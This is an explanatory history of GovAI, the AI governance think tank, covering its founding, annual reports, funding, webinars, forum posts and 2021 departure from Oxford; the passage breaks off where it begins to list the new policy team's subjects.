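# GovAI's newsletter, annual reports and public communications, 2019 to 2025

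## GovAI at Oxford and its annual reports for 2018, 2019 and 2020

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a think tank with offices in London and Washington, DC. Its staff study the security risks and economic effects of advanced artificial intelligence, advise governments and AI companies, and run fellowships for people entering the field. Until 2021 it was a small research group at the University of Oxford, inside the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). FHI was led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and its academics worked on large questions about humanity's prospects until it closed in 2024. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who came from Yale, directed GovAI while it was at Oxford.

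In *AI Governance*, a research agenda for the field, Dafoe (2018) defined AI governance as the study of how humanity can best navigate the transition to advanced AI systems. He compared it with AI safety, whose researchers ask technical questions about how to build AI, while governance researchers study the institutions and settings in which people build and use it. The three parts of his agenda covered the technical landscape; the politics between firms, governments and publics; and the institutions that people would ideally create. Dafoe concentrated on extreme risks and said he was writing for scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who gave such risks priority. He named the effective altruism community, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, as part of this audience. Many of GovAI's early readers came from that community.

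GovAI published its first annual report on its work in 2018, and two more followed before it left Oxford.

### Founding date and early names

Sources differ on when GovAI was founded. GovAI says on its current website that it was founded at Yale in 2016 and became an academic centre at Oxford in 2018. The *Centre for the Governance of AI* entry on the EA Forum, a public discussion site of the effective altruism movement, gives the founding date as 2018, as part of FHI.

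Documents from the time support both years, though the Yale part needs a qualification. In the Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016*, the institute reported that Carrick Flynn and Dafoe had established a Global Politics of AI Research Group with eleven research members and more than thirty volunteers. Dafoe was then an assistant professor at Yale, but Flynn was FHI's own research project manager, and FHI listed the group among its achievements for the year. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom*, a page for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds AI safety research, traced another line of descent. In that account GovAI grew out of Bostrom's Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Center, which dates from 2015, and Bostrom and Dafoe directed GovAI together. (The page has a 2016 date but mentions a report from March 2018, so someone must have revised it.)

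The Open Philanthropy Project, which became GovAI's largest funder and took the name Coefficient Giving in 2025, continued to fund Dafoe's research when he moved from Yale to Oxford. In July 2017 it awarded Yale two gifts totalling $299,320 for his research, according to Good Ventures' *Yale University — Research on the Global Politics of AI*. Dafoe planned to do part of the work at FHI. Open Philanthropy then recommended a further £323,646 to Oxford for the same line of research.

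The group's name took longer to settle. Introducing a 2017 talk by Dafoe, Nathan Labenz called it the "AI Politics and Policy Group". The Future of Life Institute titled its grant *Governance of AI Programme*, and the University of Oxford also called Dafoe director of the Governance of AI Program. By May 2018, the podcast interview *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) was introducing him as director of the Center for the Governance of AI. Dafoe told Wiblin that almost a dozen people had recently come together under that name. His research agenda that August had "Centre" on the cover and "Program" in a footnote.

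In its 2018 annual report, GovAI officially announced its new name, already several months old, as a way of "signalling our growth to date" and its plans for more. GovAI had begun in 2016 as a loose group based partly at Yale and partly at FHI, and in 2018 it became an Oxford centre with a settled name.

### Why a group of five published an annual report

As a handful of researchers inside a university, GovAI had little formal need to publish an annual report, but it had a model in FHI, which was in the same building. FHI's 2016 review covered its publications, meetings with governments, fundraising and staff, and GovAI's reports cover much the same topics. GovAI also depended on grants and wanted to hire, and the reports' contents suggest that both were motives for publishing them.

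GovAI gave funding amounts only in its 2018 report: £13.3 million from Open Philanthropy, $276,000 from the Future of Life Institute, and a $250,000 grant from the Ethics and Governance of AI Fund on which it had worked with the political scientist Baobao Zhang. The £13.3 million went to FHI as a whole, and GovAI did not specify its own share. In the 2019 and 2020 reports, Dafoe thanked funders by name, including Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute in both years and the European Research Council in 2020.

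Readers need other sources to connect GovAI's funding to its activities. The Longterm Wiki's *Centre for the Governance of AI — General Support (2020)* reproduces the text of a $450,000 Open Philanthropy grant, which GovAI intended to spend on visits by two senior researchers and a postdoc. In its 2020 report, GovAI welcomed Joslyn Barnhart and Robert Trager as visiting senior research fellows and Eoghan Stafford as a visiting researcher. The grant probably paid for these three, since their roles closely match the plan, but GovAI doesn't make that link in the report.

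Markus Anderljung, who ran GovAI's operations and policy engagement, announced the 2018 report on the Effective Altruism Forum in a short post, *Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI) Annual Report*, which also pointed readers to job openings. The 2019 and 2020 reports listed him as the contact for prospective colleagues.

### Three reports on one plan

Each report opens with a letter from Dafoe. Most of the rest is an annotated list of publications, followed by talks, interviews and events. The report ends with a short section on team and growth.

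Parts of Dafoe's letter hardly changed from year to year. Each time, he found it "heartening to see" how rapidly the field was growing. But his claim about the subject's importance changed. In 2018 he called AI governance "the most important global issue of the coming decades" and added that it remained highly neglected. In 2019 he repeated the claim about importance but dropped the one about neglect. In 2020 he wrote that AI governance would become "among the most important global issues". He gave no reason for the changes, though it is awkward to call a field neglected while describing its rapid growth.

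The figures below are GovAI's own.

| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 5, full-time | 7 | 9 |
| Affiliates and collaborators | no number given | 16 | 21 |
| Publications | over 10 research outputs | 1 major report, 9 academic publications, 4 op-eds, 1 doctoral thesis | 2 major reports, 15 academic publications, 1 syllabus, 5 op-eds or blog posts |
| Fellows | no fellowship yet | 5 | 7 |

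For 2018, GovAI's evidence of its reach was mostly press coverage. Its main example was *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of how people might use AI to cause harm and how to prevent it. GovAI counted coverage in over 50 outlets, including the BBC and *The New York Times*. It also reported that dozens of outlets had cited Jeffrey Ding's study of Chinese AI strategy, *Deciphering China's AI Dream*. A survey of machine learning researchers about when AI would outperform people had been the 16th most discussed article of 2017, according to Altmetric, a company that tracks online mentions of research.

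Some of this credit also belonged to others. GovAI said that it and FHI had "incubated and largely prepared" the *Malicious Use* report. CSER, in Cambridge, included Shahar Avin's public engagement around the same work in its *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Six Month Report*. Both centres had a fair claim, but anyone adding up their reports would count the work twice. GovAI also included about 50 media engagements by Bostrom, along with his appearances at Jeff Bezos's private conference and at a summit convened by President Macron. Bostrom directed all of FHI, and little in that list is specific to GovAI.

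The first report encouraged potential recruits but offered them little else, because GovAI had more applications than it could process. It had just hired Anderljung and Jade Leung, who together were equivalent to one and a half full-time project managers, and it was working with FHI's operations staff to widen its hiring. It was counting on two FHI schemes to bring in new talent, a doctoral scholarship and the Research Scholars Programme.

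In 2019 GovAI launched its own scheme, the GovAI Fellowship. It received over 250 applications and took 5 fellows that summer, an acceptance rate of at most 2%. Dafoe's letter in that year's report now listed the fellowship, research posts, collaboration and senior visits as ways to get involved. The report also included news of GovAI's first doctoral graduate, Leung, whose thesis traced how control over aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography had shifted as each technology matured.

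In 2019, more of GovAI's evidence of its reach involved governments. Ding and Helen Toner testified to the US Congress about AI in China. GovAI led a joint submission to the US government on technical standards for AI, and Dafoe spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Ding's newsletter, which translated Chinese writing on AI, had passed 6,000 subscribers. GovAI also added a separate list of work by its affiliates. The list included OpenAI's post introducing the GPT-2 language model because Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the post, was affiliated with both organisations. Listing this work separately was sensible because affiliates outnumbered researchers by more than two to one.

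In 2020 the measures became more targeted. NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conference, had begun to require authors to include a statement of their work's broader impact, and researchers from GovAI and elsewhere wrote a guide to writing these statements. GovAI reported over 14,000 views of the guide and compared that with the roughly 12,000 abstracts that the conference received. The view count doesn't show how many people read the guide or followed its advice, but the comparison at least relates to the guide's intended audience, which a list of newspapers does not. GovAI also reported that two essays had won prizes from the Effective Altruism Forum, one by Dafoe on how AI governance work might have an effect and one by Ben Garfinkel on long-run economic growth.

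GovAI was more exact about shared credit in this report than in 2018. For a paper on how AI developers could make their claims verifiable, it said that OpenAI researchers had led the work and that, of the 59 authors, 3 were GovAI researchers and 6 were affiliates. Workshops and a new series of webinars replaced the long list of speeches.

The fellowship took 7 people in 2020, with an acceptance rate of around 5%. That implies about 140 applicants, far fewer than the year before, although GovAI did not explain how it calculated the rate. GovAI had planned a spring and a summer cohort for 2020, but afterwards described only "another round". Leung left the management team, and Alexis Carlier joined it as a project manager.

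### The same work in successive reports

GovAI's publication totals rose each year, but some works appear in more than one year's total. One example comes from a survey in which Zhang and Dafoe, working with the polling firm YouGov, asked 2,000 Americans about automation at work, international cooperation and which institutions they trusted to develop and regulate AI. In the 2019 report, GovAI listed the full results first, as its one major report of the year. It also listed a conference paper by Zhang and Dafoe on the survey's governance questions and, under op-eds and other public work, a report on public opinion and AI regulation that Zhang wrote for the Brookings Institution. In 2020, GovAI listed the conference paper again, with a note that the full results dated from 2019.

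The Windfall Clause proposed that AI developers promise in advance to share a large part of their profits if they ever captured an extremely large part of the world economy. It appeared in the 2019 report as a conference paper. The full report came out in January 2020, as Gertler (2020) recorded at the time in *EA Organization Updates*, a monthly round-up of news from effective altruist organisations. In its 2020 annual report, GovAI combined the paper and the full report into one entry, and added that the project had inspired the Partnership on AI, a body that brings companies and nonprofits together, to launch its Shared Prosperity Initiative. GovAI was claiming that another organisation had acted on its research, which is a larger claim than any press count, but it offered no supporting statement from the Partnership.

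Of the 17 entries in the academic lists for 2020, six had appeared in earlier annual reports and 11 were new. Besides the survey report and Leung's thesis, the main list for 2019 has three articles and chapters and six conference papers, which matches the nine academic publications in Dafoe's letter. All six papers were for a conference on AI, ethics and society that would not meet until February 2020. The 17 entries for 2020 again match the letter, which lists two major reports and 15 academic publications. Five of them are conference papers from the previous year's nine publications. The sixth repeated entry, a chapter by Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn on policy for superintelligent AI, was already in the 2018 report under a slightly different title, and FHI had announced a working paper version in 2016.

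The 2019 total also includes earlier work, though less of it. Two of its nine publications, Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* and Garfinkel and Dafoe's paper on the balance between attack and defence, had been listed as manuscripts in the 2018 report and were since published in journals. This is normal in academia, where a paper can take years to go from draft to print, and GovAI sometimes mentioned the earlier version. But the totals overstate how fast new research was appearing, so the titles are a better guide.

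### When the reports came out

GovAI's website dates the 2019 and 2020 reports to 31 December of each year, but the evidence is against both dates. Gertler listed the 2019 report among the news of January 2020, next to the full Windfall Clause report. The 2020 report includes an affiliate's working paper dated 2021. The December 2020 edition of *EA Organization Updates* lists three of Dafoe's papers from that month, all of which are in the annual report, but doesn't mention the report itself. GovAI was still expecting to open fellowship applications in spring 2021, so the report most likely came out in the first months of that year. The 2018 report is harder to date. It refers to "this year's" effective altruism conferences and looks ahead to 2019, which suggests that it was written around the turn of the year.

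The versions now online also differ slightly from the originals. Dafoe signed the 2018 letter as director of the "Center for the Governance of AI" in the copy Anderljung posted on the forum, but as director of "GovAI" in the website's copy. When Anderljung shared the 2020 report on the forum, a reader noticed that a paper on privacy had the description of a different paper, on near-term and long-term AI risks. The website now has the right description but still places the privacy paper in the proceedings of the February 2020 conference, ten months before the round-up listed it as new, so part of the copying error may remain.

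## Newsletter, webinars and forum posts, 2019 to 2022

Between annual reports, people could follow GovAI's work through public lectures, staff posts on the EA Forum and elsewhere, and, from 2020, webinars. GovAI also has an email newsletter today, but the newsletter's early history is unclear.

### The newsletter and ChinAI

GovAI has a mailing list, though it apparently doesn't plan to write to it often. On its homepage, as saved by Longterm Wiki in February 2026, it offered visitors the annual report and "rare updates about programmes and opportunities". In its July 2026 privacy notice, GovAI says it may track when people who sign up for "our newsletters" open emails and click on links.

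There is less evidence for earlier years. GovAI's dated list of blog posts goes back to 2018 and includes annual reports, research posts and round-ups of its fellows' work, but no newsletter issues. The EA Forum's list of posts about GovAI includes no research digests (periodic summaries of an organisation's recent publications), but it is incomplete, since it also omits the posts announcing the 2018 and 2019 reports. The clearest sign of a mailing list from this period is in the 2021 annual report, where GovAI invited readers to sign up for updates about its 2022 events. No back issues appear to be public, so it is unclear when the newsletter began, how often it came out or what it usually contained. The annual report, which briefly described most publications, was the nearest thing to a digest.

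The newsletter that GovAI publicised was ChinAI, which belonged to one of its researchers, Jeffrey Ding. In its 2019 report, GovAI listed ChinAI among op-eds and other public work and mentioned its 6,000 subscribers. Pandaily's *Ep. 69* (2020), a podcast episode on a news site about Chinese technology, also introduced Ding as the creator of a free weekly newsletter. Because the subscribers were Ding's, the figure doesn't show how many people GovAI could reach by email.

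GovAI could also reach readers through other people's newsletters. Rohin Shah, who wrote one about technical research on AI alignment, highlighted GovAI's 2019 annual report and summarised it in one sentence: "This is exactly what it sounds like." Shah found governance papers illuminating but didn't usually highlight them, because the newsletter was mainly for people trying to stop powerful AI systems from working against their users. That issue included several governance papers, but Shah highlighted only the annual report.

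### From lectures to webinars

GovAI held its 2019 public events in Oxford and named four of them in its report for that year. Silvia Chiappa and William Isaac, researchers at the AI company DeepMind, spoke about fairness in machine learning. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, discussed how autonomous weapons might affect deterrence and stability. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, spoke about securing computers that can act on the physical world. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, discussed the consequences of a "technology tsunami".

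When the pandemic stopped in-person meetings, GovAI began a webinar series with Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, on the governance and economics of AI. GovAI announced on the EA Forum that the first session would be on 20 May 2020. It expected the series to interest effective altruists considering careers in AI governance or economics, but said the speakers would often come from outside their community. It also asked readers to suggest speakers in the comments, but nobody did.

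GovAI listed five webinars in its 2020 report and four more in its 2021 report.

| Year | Speakers | Subject | Discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Daron Acemoğlu, Diane Coyle, Joseph Stiglitz | COVID-19 and the economics of AI | Allan Dafoe, Anton Korinek |
| 2020 | Noah Feldman | Facebook's Oversight Board | Sophie-Charlotte Fischer, Gillian Hadfield |
| 2020 | Ben Jones, Chad Jones | Economic growth in the long run | Anton Korinek, Rachael Ngai, Phil Trammell |
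| 2020 | Margaret Roberts | Censorship and AI | Jeffrey Ding, Allan Dafoe |
| 2020 | Carles Boix, Tim Besley | Technological change and democratic capitalism | Allan Dafoe |
| 2021 | David Autor, Katya Klinova, Ioana Marinescu | The future of work | None named |
| 2021 | Joseph Stiglitz, Anton Korinek | AI and inequality | None named |
| 2021 | Stephanie Bell, Katya Klinova | Designing AI to benefit workers | None named |
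| 2021 | Audrey Tang, Hélène Landemore | Digital democracy in Taiwan | None named |

There may have been a sixth webinar in 2020. OxTalks, the University of Oxford's events listing, included another event in the series, a discussion between Carl Frey, Michael Osborne and Helen Toner on why China would not win a race for AI dominance. GovAI left it out of the annual report, and the listing alone doesn't show that the event went ahead.

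Six of the nine speakers in 2020 were economists, two were political scientists and one was a law professor. Nobody from an AI laboratory spoke, although two of the previous year's lecturers had come from DeepMind. Korinek's part in the series and Dafoe's background help explain this. When Dafoe introduced Boix in GovAI's *Carles Boix and Sir Tim Besley on Democratic Capitalism at the Crossroads*, he recalled that reading one of Boix's earlier books in 2003 had influenced his decision to pursue a career in political science.

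The topics also differed from the original plan. In the forum announcement, GovAI had suggested sessions on export controls for chipmaking equipment and on forecasts of AI progress, but neither subject is in the lists for 2020 or 2021. Three of the four webinars in 2021 were about jobs or inequality. Klinova, who spoke at two of them, oversaw the Partnership on AI's work on shared prosperity, according to the speaker biographies in GovAI's *David Autor, Katya Klinova, Ioana Marinescu on the Work of the Future*. GovAI had said in its 2020 report that its Windfall Clause project inspired that work. Klinova's two appearances make this claim more plausible because they show that the organisations were in contact, but they don't confirm it.

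Most sessions in 2020 were run like academic seminars. One or two guests presented their research, the discussants responded, and the moderator then asked them questions. Viewers typed in questions and voted for the ones they most wanted answered. Dafoe also used the webinars to recruit. He opened the session with Feldman by announcing that GovAI was hiring a project manager and researchers at every level of seniority.

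Afterwards GovAI put a recording and a transcript on its website, and sometimes the slides too. It edited the transcripts only lightly, and Feldman's has a passage marked "garbled". The University of Virginia's Darden business school republished excerpts from the first webinar in *Is COVID-19 Accelerating Automation*. GovAI gave no attendance figures in its annual reports. The best surviving indication of the audience is Dafoe's remark at the first session that people from Portugal, Shanghai and Brazil were in the chat.

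### The argument of the first webinar

GovAI published the full transcript of the opening session as *COVID-19 and the Economics of AI*. Korinek, who moderated, asked what people could learn about automation from the pandemic. Economists worry that smart machines will replace workers rather than make them more productive, which would lower wages or cause unemployment. The lockdowns had just destroyed hundreds of millions of jobs, and Korinek thought that governments' responses might show how well they would cope if machines did the same.

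Acemoğlu began with the share of US national income that goes to workers, which had fallen sharply since about 2000. He and his co-author Pascual Restrepo attributed most of the fall to automation, which reduces demand for labour by taking over tasks that people used to do. Other innovations increase that demand by creating new tasks for people. In the four decades after the Second World War the two effects roughly balanced, and the private-sector wage bill grew by more than 2% a year. Over the following three decades machines displaced labour 30 to 40% faster than before, while new tasks raised demand for it 30 to 40% more slowly.

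Acemoğlu blamed this partly on tax. The United States taxed labour at a roughly constant rate but had cut taxes on software and equipment almost to zero, so firms had a reason to automate even where machines were hardly more productive than workers. He feared the pandemic would make the imbalance worse, because firms were turning to AI while their staff were locked down. He admitted that the evidence for this came from surveys and that hard data did not yet exist.

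Coyle was more concerned with the limits of the technology. A machine learning system maximises a precisely defined objective, she said, whereas governments often leave their objectives vague on purpose so that people who disagree can still act together. Models also fail when a crisis changes the relationships they rely on. She wanted tougher competition policy for the large technology companies, which the pandemic was making even more powerful. She also argued that during an epidemic, one person's health and location mattered so much to everyone else that the public interest in sharing this data outweighed privacy. Acemoğlu said he had partly changed his mind about this. He had seen control of data by companies and governments as a threat to democracy, but now accepted more sharing in an emergency if governments planned in advance to strengthen privacy afterwards.

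Stiglitz agreed with Acemoğlu that the pandemic had made workers more expensive relative to machines, saying "Robots don't get the coronavirus". He was more worried about political institutions. The US Congress had made paid sick leave compulsory for COVID-19, but after lobbying it exempted companies with more than 500 workers, which employed almost half of the private-sector workforce. Stiglitz thought this suggested that governments might fail to spread the gains from AI even if they knew how.

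The main disagreement came when audience members asked whether everyone would benefit from automation. Stiglitz said that greater wealth could in principle make every group better off, through taxes, competition policy and changes to intellectual property. Acemoğlu disagreed "ever so slightly". He argued that automation doesn't always raise productivity, and that no period of automation alone had produced broadly shared prosperity. He also didn't believe governments could automate first and redistribute later, because a stable democracy needs most people to earn decent wages in the market. He therefore thought the priority was to change the kind of AI that companies built. Stiglitz supported this, and suggested that companies might choose different technologies if workers had seats on their boards.

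The discussion focused little on the extreme risks in Dafoe's 2018 research agenda. Dafoe mentioned human oversight of highly intelligent systems in his introduction, but the panel hardly returned to it, and most of the machines in Acemoğlu's data were forerunners of AI, such as industrial robots and specialised software. For economists new to GovAI, this was probably an easier introduction than extreme risks.

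### Feldman and Boix

Feldman's session was closer to AI governance as GovAI understood it. In *The Design of Facebook's Oversight Board*, he explained how he came to propose something like a supreme court for Facebook. Its members would rule on which posts the company should remove and would publish their reasons. An independent trust would pay them, so that Facebook could not simply dismiss members whose decisions it disliked.

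Feldman agreed that Facebook had acted out of self-interest, but he could think of no person or institution that had given up power for any other reason. He thought the company needed the public's trust and that only real independence would earn it. He then considered what AI companies might copy, including the committees that review research in universities and hospitals. Feldman had advised Facebook about the board for nearly three years, so he was defending his own design, and the board had not yet begun its work. Dafoe saw AI governance as a similar "constitutional moment", when people could set up institutions that would shape decisions for decades.

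Boix divided the history of industrial capitalism into three periods, each named after a place. In nineteenth-century Manchester, machines replaced artisans and increased the demand for unskilled labour. In Detroit, the assembly line raised the wages of semi-skilled workers and helped to create a prosperous working class that supported democracy. Silicon Valley's computers then automated routine jobs, and inequality grew again. Boix did not conclude that democracy would fail this time. He pointed out that rich countries are far richer than they were in the nineteenth century and better able to respond. His data, which ran to 2015, also showed no rise in the number of democracies breaking down.

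### The seminars planned for 2022

In its 2021 report, GovAI announced seminars for spring 2022 with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI; Paul Scharre, a specialist in military AI; and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy. This would have been a marked change from a programme of academic economists. It is unclear whether the seminars took place. GovAI's list of 2022 blog posts omits them, but it also omits the earlier webinars, so their absence isn't evidence that GovAI cancelled them.

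### Essays and announcements on the EA Forum

GovAI's staff used the EA Forum to post announcements and to argue about ideas, and readers responded very differently to the two. The forum gives each post a score in points by adding up readers' votes.

| Post | Points | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement of the 2018 annual report | 24 | 0 |
| Announcement of the webinars, 2020 | 16 | 0 |
| Dafoe's essay on AI governance, September 2020 | 265 | 20 |
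| Anderljung's question-and-answer session, September 2020 | 49 | 24 |
| Transcript of a talk by Baobao Zhang, January 2021 | 9 | 0 |
| Anderljung and Carlier's research ideas, June 2021 | 102 | 5 |
| Korinek's announcement of an online course, December 2021 | 84 | 6 |

Anderljung announced the 2019 report in two sentences and asked for "questions and thoughts in the comments below", but the post has no comments. He made the same request a year later in *Centre for the Governance of AI 2020 Annual Report*. This time readers replied, in part with corrections. One pointed out that he had linked to the previous year's report by mistake. The announcements started almost no public discussion, though some readers may have followed the links and had nothing to add, and Anderljung had also given an email address for questions.

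Dafoe's essay, *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact*, did much better. Besides winning its forum prize, it received more votes than any other post that September, according to GovAI. The essay explained how work on AI governance might do good, for readers who gave great weight to the long-term future. Dafoe argued that because nobody knew what form the technical and geopolitical problems would take, the field should build up many kinds of expertise instead of concentrating on one. This was also a defence of GovAI's own wide range of topics, and he repeated it in that year's annual report.

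Garfinkel's prize was for the same month. His forum essay, *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, examined the claim that economic growth had sped up in proportion to the size of the world economy from the Neolithic Revolution until the twentieth century. If that were true, growth might one day accelerate dramatically again. GovAI's webinar that year with the economists Ben Jones and Chad Jones addressed a closely related question.

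Four days after Dafoe posted his essay, Anderljung invited forum readers to ask him anything. The session drew more comments than the essay but less than a fifth of the points. One would expect many comments on a post meant only to collect questions, but they also suggest that readers would talk to GovAI's staff when they had a specific reason to.

In 2021 the posts became more practical. Anderljung and Alexis Carlier published *Some AI Governance Research Ideas*, and Korinek introduced a free online course on the economics of AI. Carlier also worked with Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett on a post about a survey of scenarios in which AI might cause an existential catastrophe. Garfinkel continued to write essays, among them one with the title *Is Democracy a Fad?*

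### The guide to NeurIPS impact statements

GovAI's staff and their colleagues used a different site, the general blogging platform Medium, to reach machine learning researchers. In 2020 they published *A Guide to Writing the NeurIPS Impact Statement* there, which covered the conference's new requirement. Its seven authors included Jan Leike of OpenAI and Yarin Gal of Oxford's computer science department, whom conference authors would have known of.

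GovAI reported 14,000 views for the guide, the largest audience figure in its 2020 report. Unlike most of the forum posts, the guide met an immediate need, since authors had to write a statement to submit a paper. GovAI also helped to organise a workshop on the broader impacts of AI research at that year's conference, and some of its staff and their co-authors wrote an article in *Nature Machine Intelligence* about the new requirement. In November 2021 Carolyn Ashurst, the guide's first author, and three colleagues released a dataset of the impact statements from all the conference's 2020 papers, with a first quantitative analysis. GovAI listed the dataset in its 2021 report. The dataset let other researchers study what authors had written, which is better evidence of the guide's influence than its view count.

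## Leaving Oxford: the announcements and reports of 2021 and 2022

GovAI left the University of Oxford in 2021 because its director, Allan Dafoe, had the chance to take a senior role at DeepMind. The university would not let him hold both posts, and GovAI's status as an Oxford research centre depended on his keeping the Oxford one. GovAI explained this on the EA Forum and said it had decided to become an independent nonprofit.

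GovAI added that it had already been considering the idea. It expected much less administration and more room for new activities, and most of its members already worked at other universities, companies and think tanks. These advantages were plausible, but the university's ruling prompted GovAI to act.

GovAI promised updates through a placeholder website and a "new mailing list". This mention of a list predates the invitation to sign up in the 2021 annual report, but GovAI didn't say whether the new list replaced an older one.

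### A conflict of interest

GovAI planned for Dafoe to stay on as co-leader, and a forum reader objected. DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and many proposals for regulating AI could affect Alphabet's share price. The reader thought that a DeepMind employee who helped to lead GovAI would have a severe conflict of interest over anything it did about regulation, or avoided doing. GovAI's research agenda included questions about when and how states might take control of AI companies, and the reader asked how Dafoe's job would influence that work. (The reader later withdrew a claim that Alphabet was obliged to try to maximise its share price, but stood by the objection.)

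GovAI replied that it would continue to study regulation. It described its policy work so far as "fairly (small c) conservative" and said it had seldom judged whether there should be more regulation or less. That was a weak answer to someone worried about what GovAI might leave undone. Its proposed rules addressed that worry more directly. Staff with a clear conflict of interest would withdraw from the decision, and no single sector (industry, policy or academia) would have a majority on the board.

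By October the plan had changed. Ben Garfinkel, who had been with GovAI and its predecessors for five years, was acting director, and Dafoe had become president, an advisory role. GovAI didn't say whether the objection had influenced this. In a later version of its conflict-of-interest page, GovAI wrote that Garfinkel had the final say on most decisions, that Dafoe chaired the advisory board, and that dual roles like Dafoe's needed "careful attention".

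### The relaunch in October 2021

GovAI announced its relaunch as a nonprofit on 29 October 2021. It said its mission was still to build a global research community that would help humanity through the transition to advanced AI. Its core research would stay largely the same, and it would keep its fellowships, seminars, mentoring and advice to decision-makers.

GovAI said the main change was the "greater flexibility" of its new structure, which would let it do more to build up the field. For the coming year, it promised a first AI governance conference and prizes for student research. It also said it would look into giving more policy advice and might try making grants or offering scholarships. GovAI expected to experiment for about two years and warned that it might stop any planned or existing activity if it wasn't convinced of the impact.

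The relaunch post mentioned Dafoe's new job but didn't explain its part in the move. That explanation was in the earlier announcement, which the post linked to. Garfinkel didn't mention the job in his letter in the annual report two months later, so the report didn't explain why GovAI had left the university.

GovAI stayed in the city of Oxford, with an office in the same building as FHI. Garfinkel was still a research fellow at FHI and head of its AI governance team. The relaunch post listed ten core staff, including Garfinkel and Dafoe, and 18 affiliates. Dafoe also joined a new advisory board with Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, the FHI philosopher Toby Ord, and Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who were both on OpenAI's board at the time. Members in such positions knew the field well, but some had potential conflicts of interest.

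According to the EA Forum's entry on GovAI, it became independent in June 2021, four months before the relaunch. The entry's footnote cites GovAI's own website from that month, probably the placeholder site. In its first announcement, GovAI said it was still setting up the organisation, forming a board and raising money. June is therefore best understood as when GovAI made its plans public, and October as when it started work in its new form.

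Even then, GovAI was not a separate legal entity. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the effective altruism movement, acted as its fiscal sponsor, meaning it received money and employed staff on GovAI's behalf. GovAI called this arrangement temporary, but it lasted until 2024.

### The 2021 annual report

GovAI published its 2021 report on 5 January 2022 and posted the full text on the EA Forum. In the opening letter, Garfinkel wrote that managing the transition had been the year's main priority. Over several months the staff had completed the exit from Oxford, arranged the fiscal sponsorship, revised the management structure, and produced a new website and branding. They had also raised $3.8 million for the coming years.

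Other sources make that total plausible. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $2,537,600 over two years, to be paid through the Centre for Effective Altruism, and its page on a later grant indicates that this one dates from December 2021. The EA Forum entry lists over $600,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which the investor Jaan Tallinn gave money, and over $170,000 from Effective Altruism Funds. The three amounts come to about $3.3 million. GovAI also thanked the Center for Emerging Risk Research and an anonymous donor, who could account for the rest. If the total included the Open Philanthropy grant, as seems likely, GovAI still depended on one funder for about two-thirds of its new money after leaving the university.

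Garfinkel said leaving Oxford had given GovAI more flexibility in hiring, fundraising, operations and programme development. He gave no examples of what the university had prevented. His priority for 2022 was to expand the team, starting with a chief of staff who would take over many of the director's duties.

GovAI gave totals for its researchers, publications and fellows in earlier reports, but not in this one. The main lists contain 24 publications, and a separate list has seven by affiliates. GovAI wrote summaries only for projects it had led or papers whose first author was on its team, so readers could see more easily which work was mainly GovAI's own. Sixteen of the 24 publications have summaries.

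Some of this research was directly relevant to policy. One report reviewed the US government's existing legal tools for shaping AI research and deployment, and how likely the government was to use each one. Another, by Waqar Zaidi and Dafoe, examined the attempt between 1944 and 1951 to put nuclear technology under international control. They found that even radical schemes can win broad support when a technology threatens human existence, but that the support may be fragile and cynical. GovAI also listed two papers apparently based on the same survey of 524 machine learning researchers, one on governance and the other on where the researchers wanted to live and work.

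Garfinkel featured *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* most prominently. The paper, by Dafoe and colleagues, is about how AI could help people and machines to cooperate, and he said it had led to the creation of a $15 million foundation. A foundation is a more concrete effect than press coverage or page views, but the paper dates from 2020, so it isn't evidence of what GovAI produced in its transitional year.

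### The anonymous donor

The report received 52 points and two comments on the forum. One was a question from the reader who had objected to Dafoe's dual role, and the other was GovAI's answer. After the relaunch, GovAI had invited this reader to comment on its new conflict-of-interest page, where it named three funders and said that it did not currently accept money from private companies. The reader welcomed the openness but wanted a policy that would also rule out company money in future.

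The annual report listed more funders than the page did. The reader had found little information about one of them, so they asked GovAI about it and pointed out that the page seemed out of date. GovAI agreed. It explained that the donor preferred to remain anonymous, which the original grant letter had not mentioned, and said it had now removed the name from the report. It also confirmed that the donor was a nonprofit whose funding came from outside the AI industry. The reader then deleted the name from the question.

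GovAI posted the report where people could reply, and a reader who had been following its funding noticed that two of its pages were inconsistent. GovAI publicly admitted the mistake. But the exchange left the report less informative, because readers who could previously look up the donor now had to trust GovAI's description. The correction also came too late for the donor, since people had already seen the name.

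### What happened to the plans

Garfinkel wrote in his letter that GovAI "may be well-placed" to organise an annual conference and offer research prizes, but the events section of the same report already gave autumn 2022 as the planned date for a first Governance of AI Conference.

The conference apparently never took place. GovAI's events page, *AI Governance Seminars*, covers events up to December 2024 and lists no conference. It lists the seminars with Sam Altman and Paul Scharre that GovAI had announced for spring 2022, but not the one with Holden Karnofsky. The page covers only "some of our events", but GovAI is unlikely to have left out its largest event. GovAI's list of blog posts mentions neither a conference nor the research prizes.

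GovAI doesn't seem to have explained the change publicly, although it had warned that it might drop plans. The change may have been deliberate. GovAI's *Annual Report 2023* credits Anne le Roux, its first head of operations after the move, with a "pivotal role" in evaluating what an independent GovAI should focus on. GovAI did organise smaller meetings, or at least raise money for them. Open Philanthropy recommended $50,532 for a workshop where computing experts would discuss how control over computing power might reduce existential risk from AI.

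The expansion of policy work did go ahead.

### The policy team

Markus Anderljung announced a new policy team on 1 August 2022, arguing that the field needed more rigorous work on what governments and AI companies should do in the next few years to prepare for advanced AI. The team would mainly develop policies for the US, the UK, the EU and AI companies, and would rely heavily on other organisations to advocate for those policies.

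It would start with three subjects:

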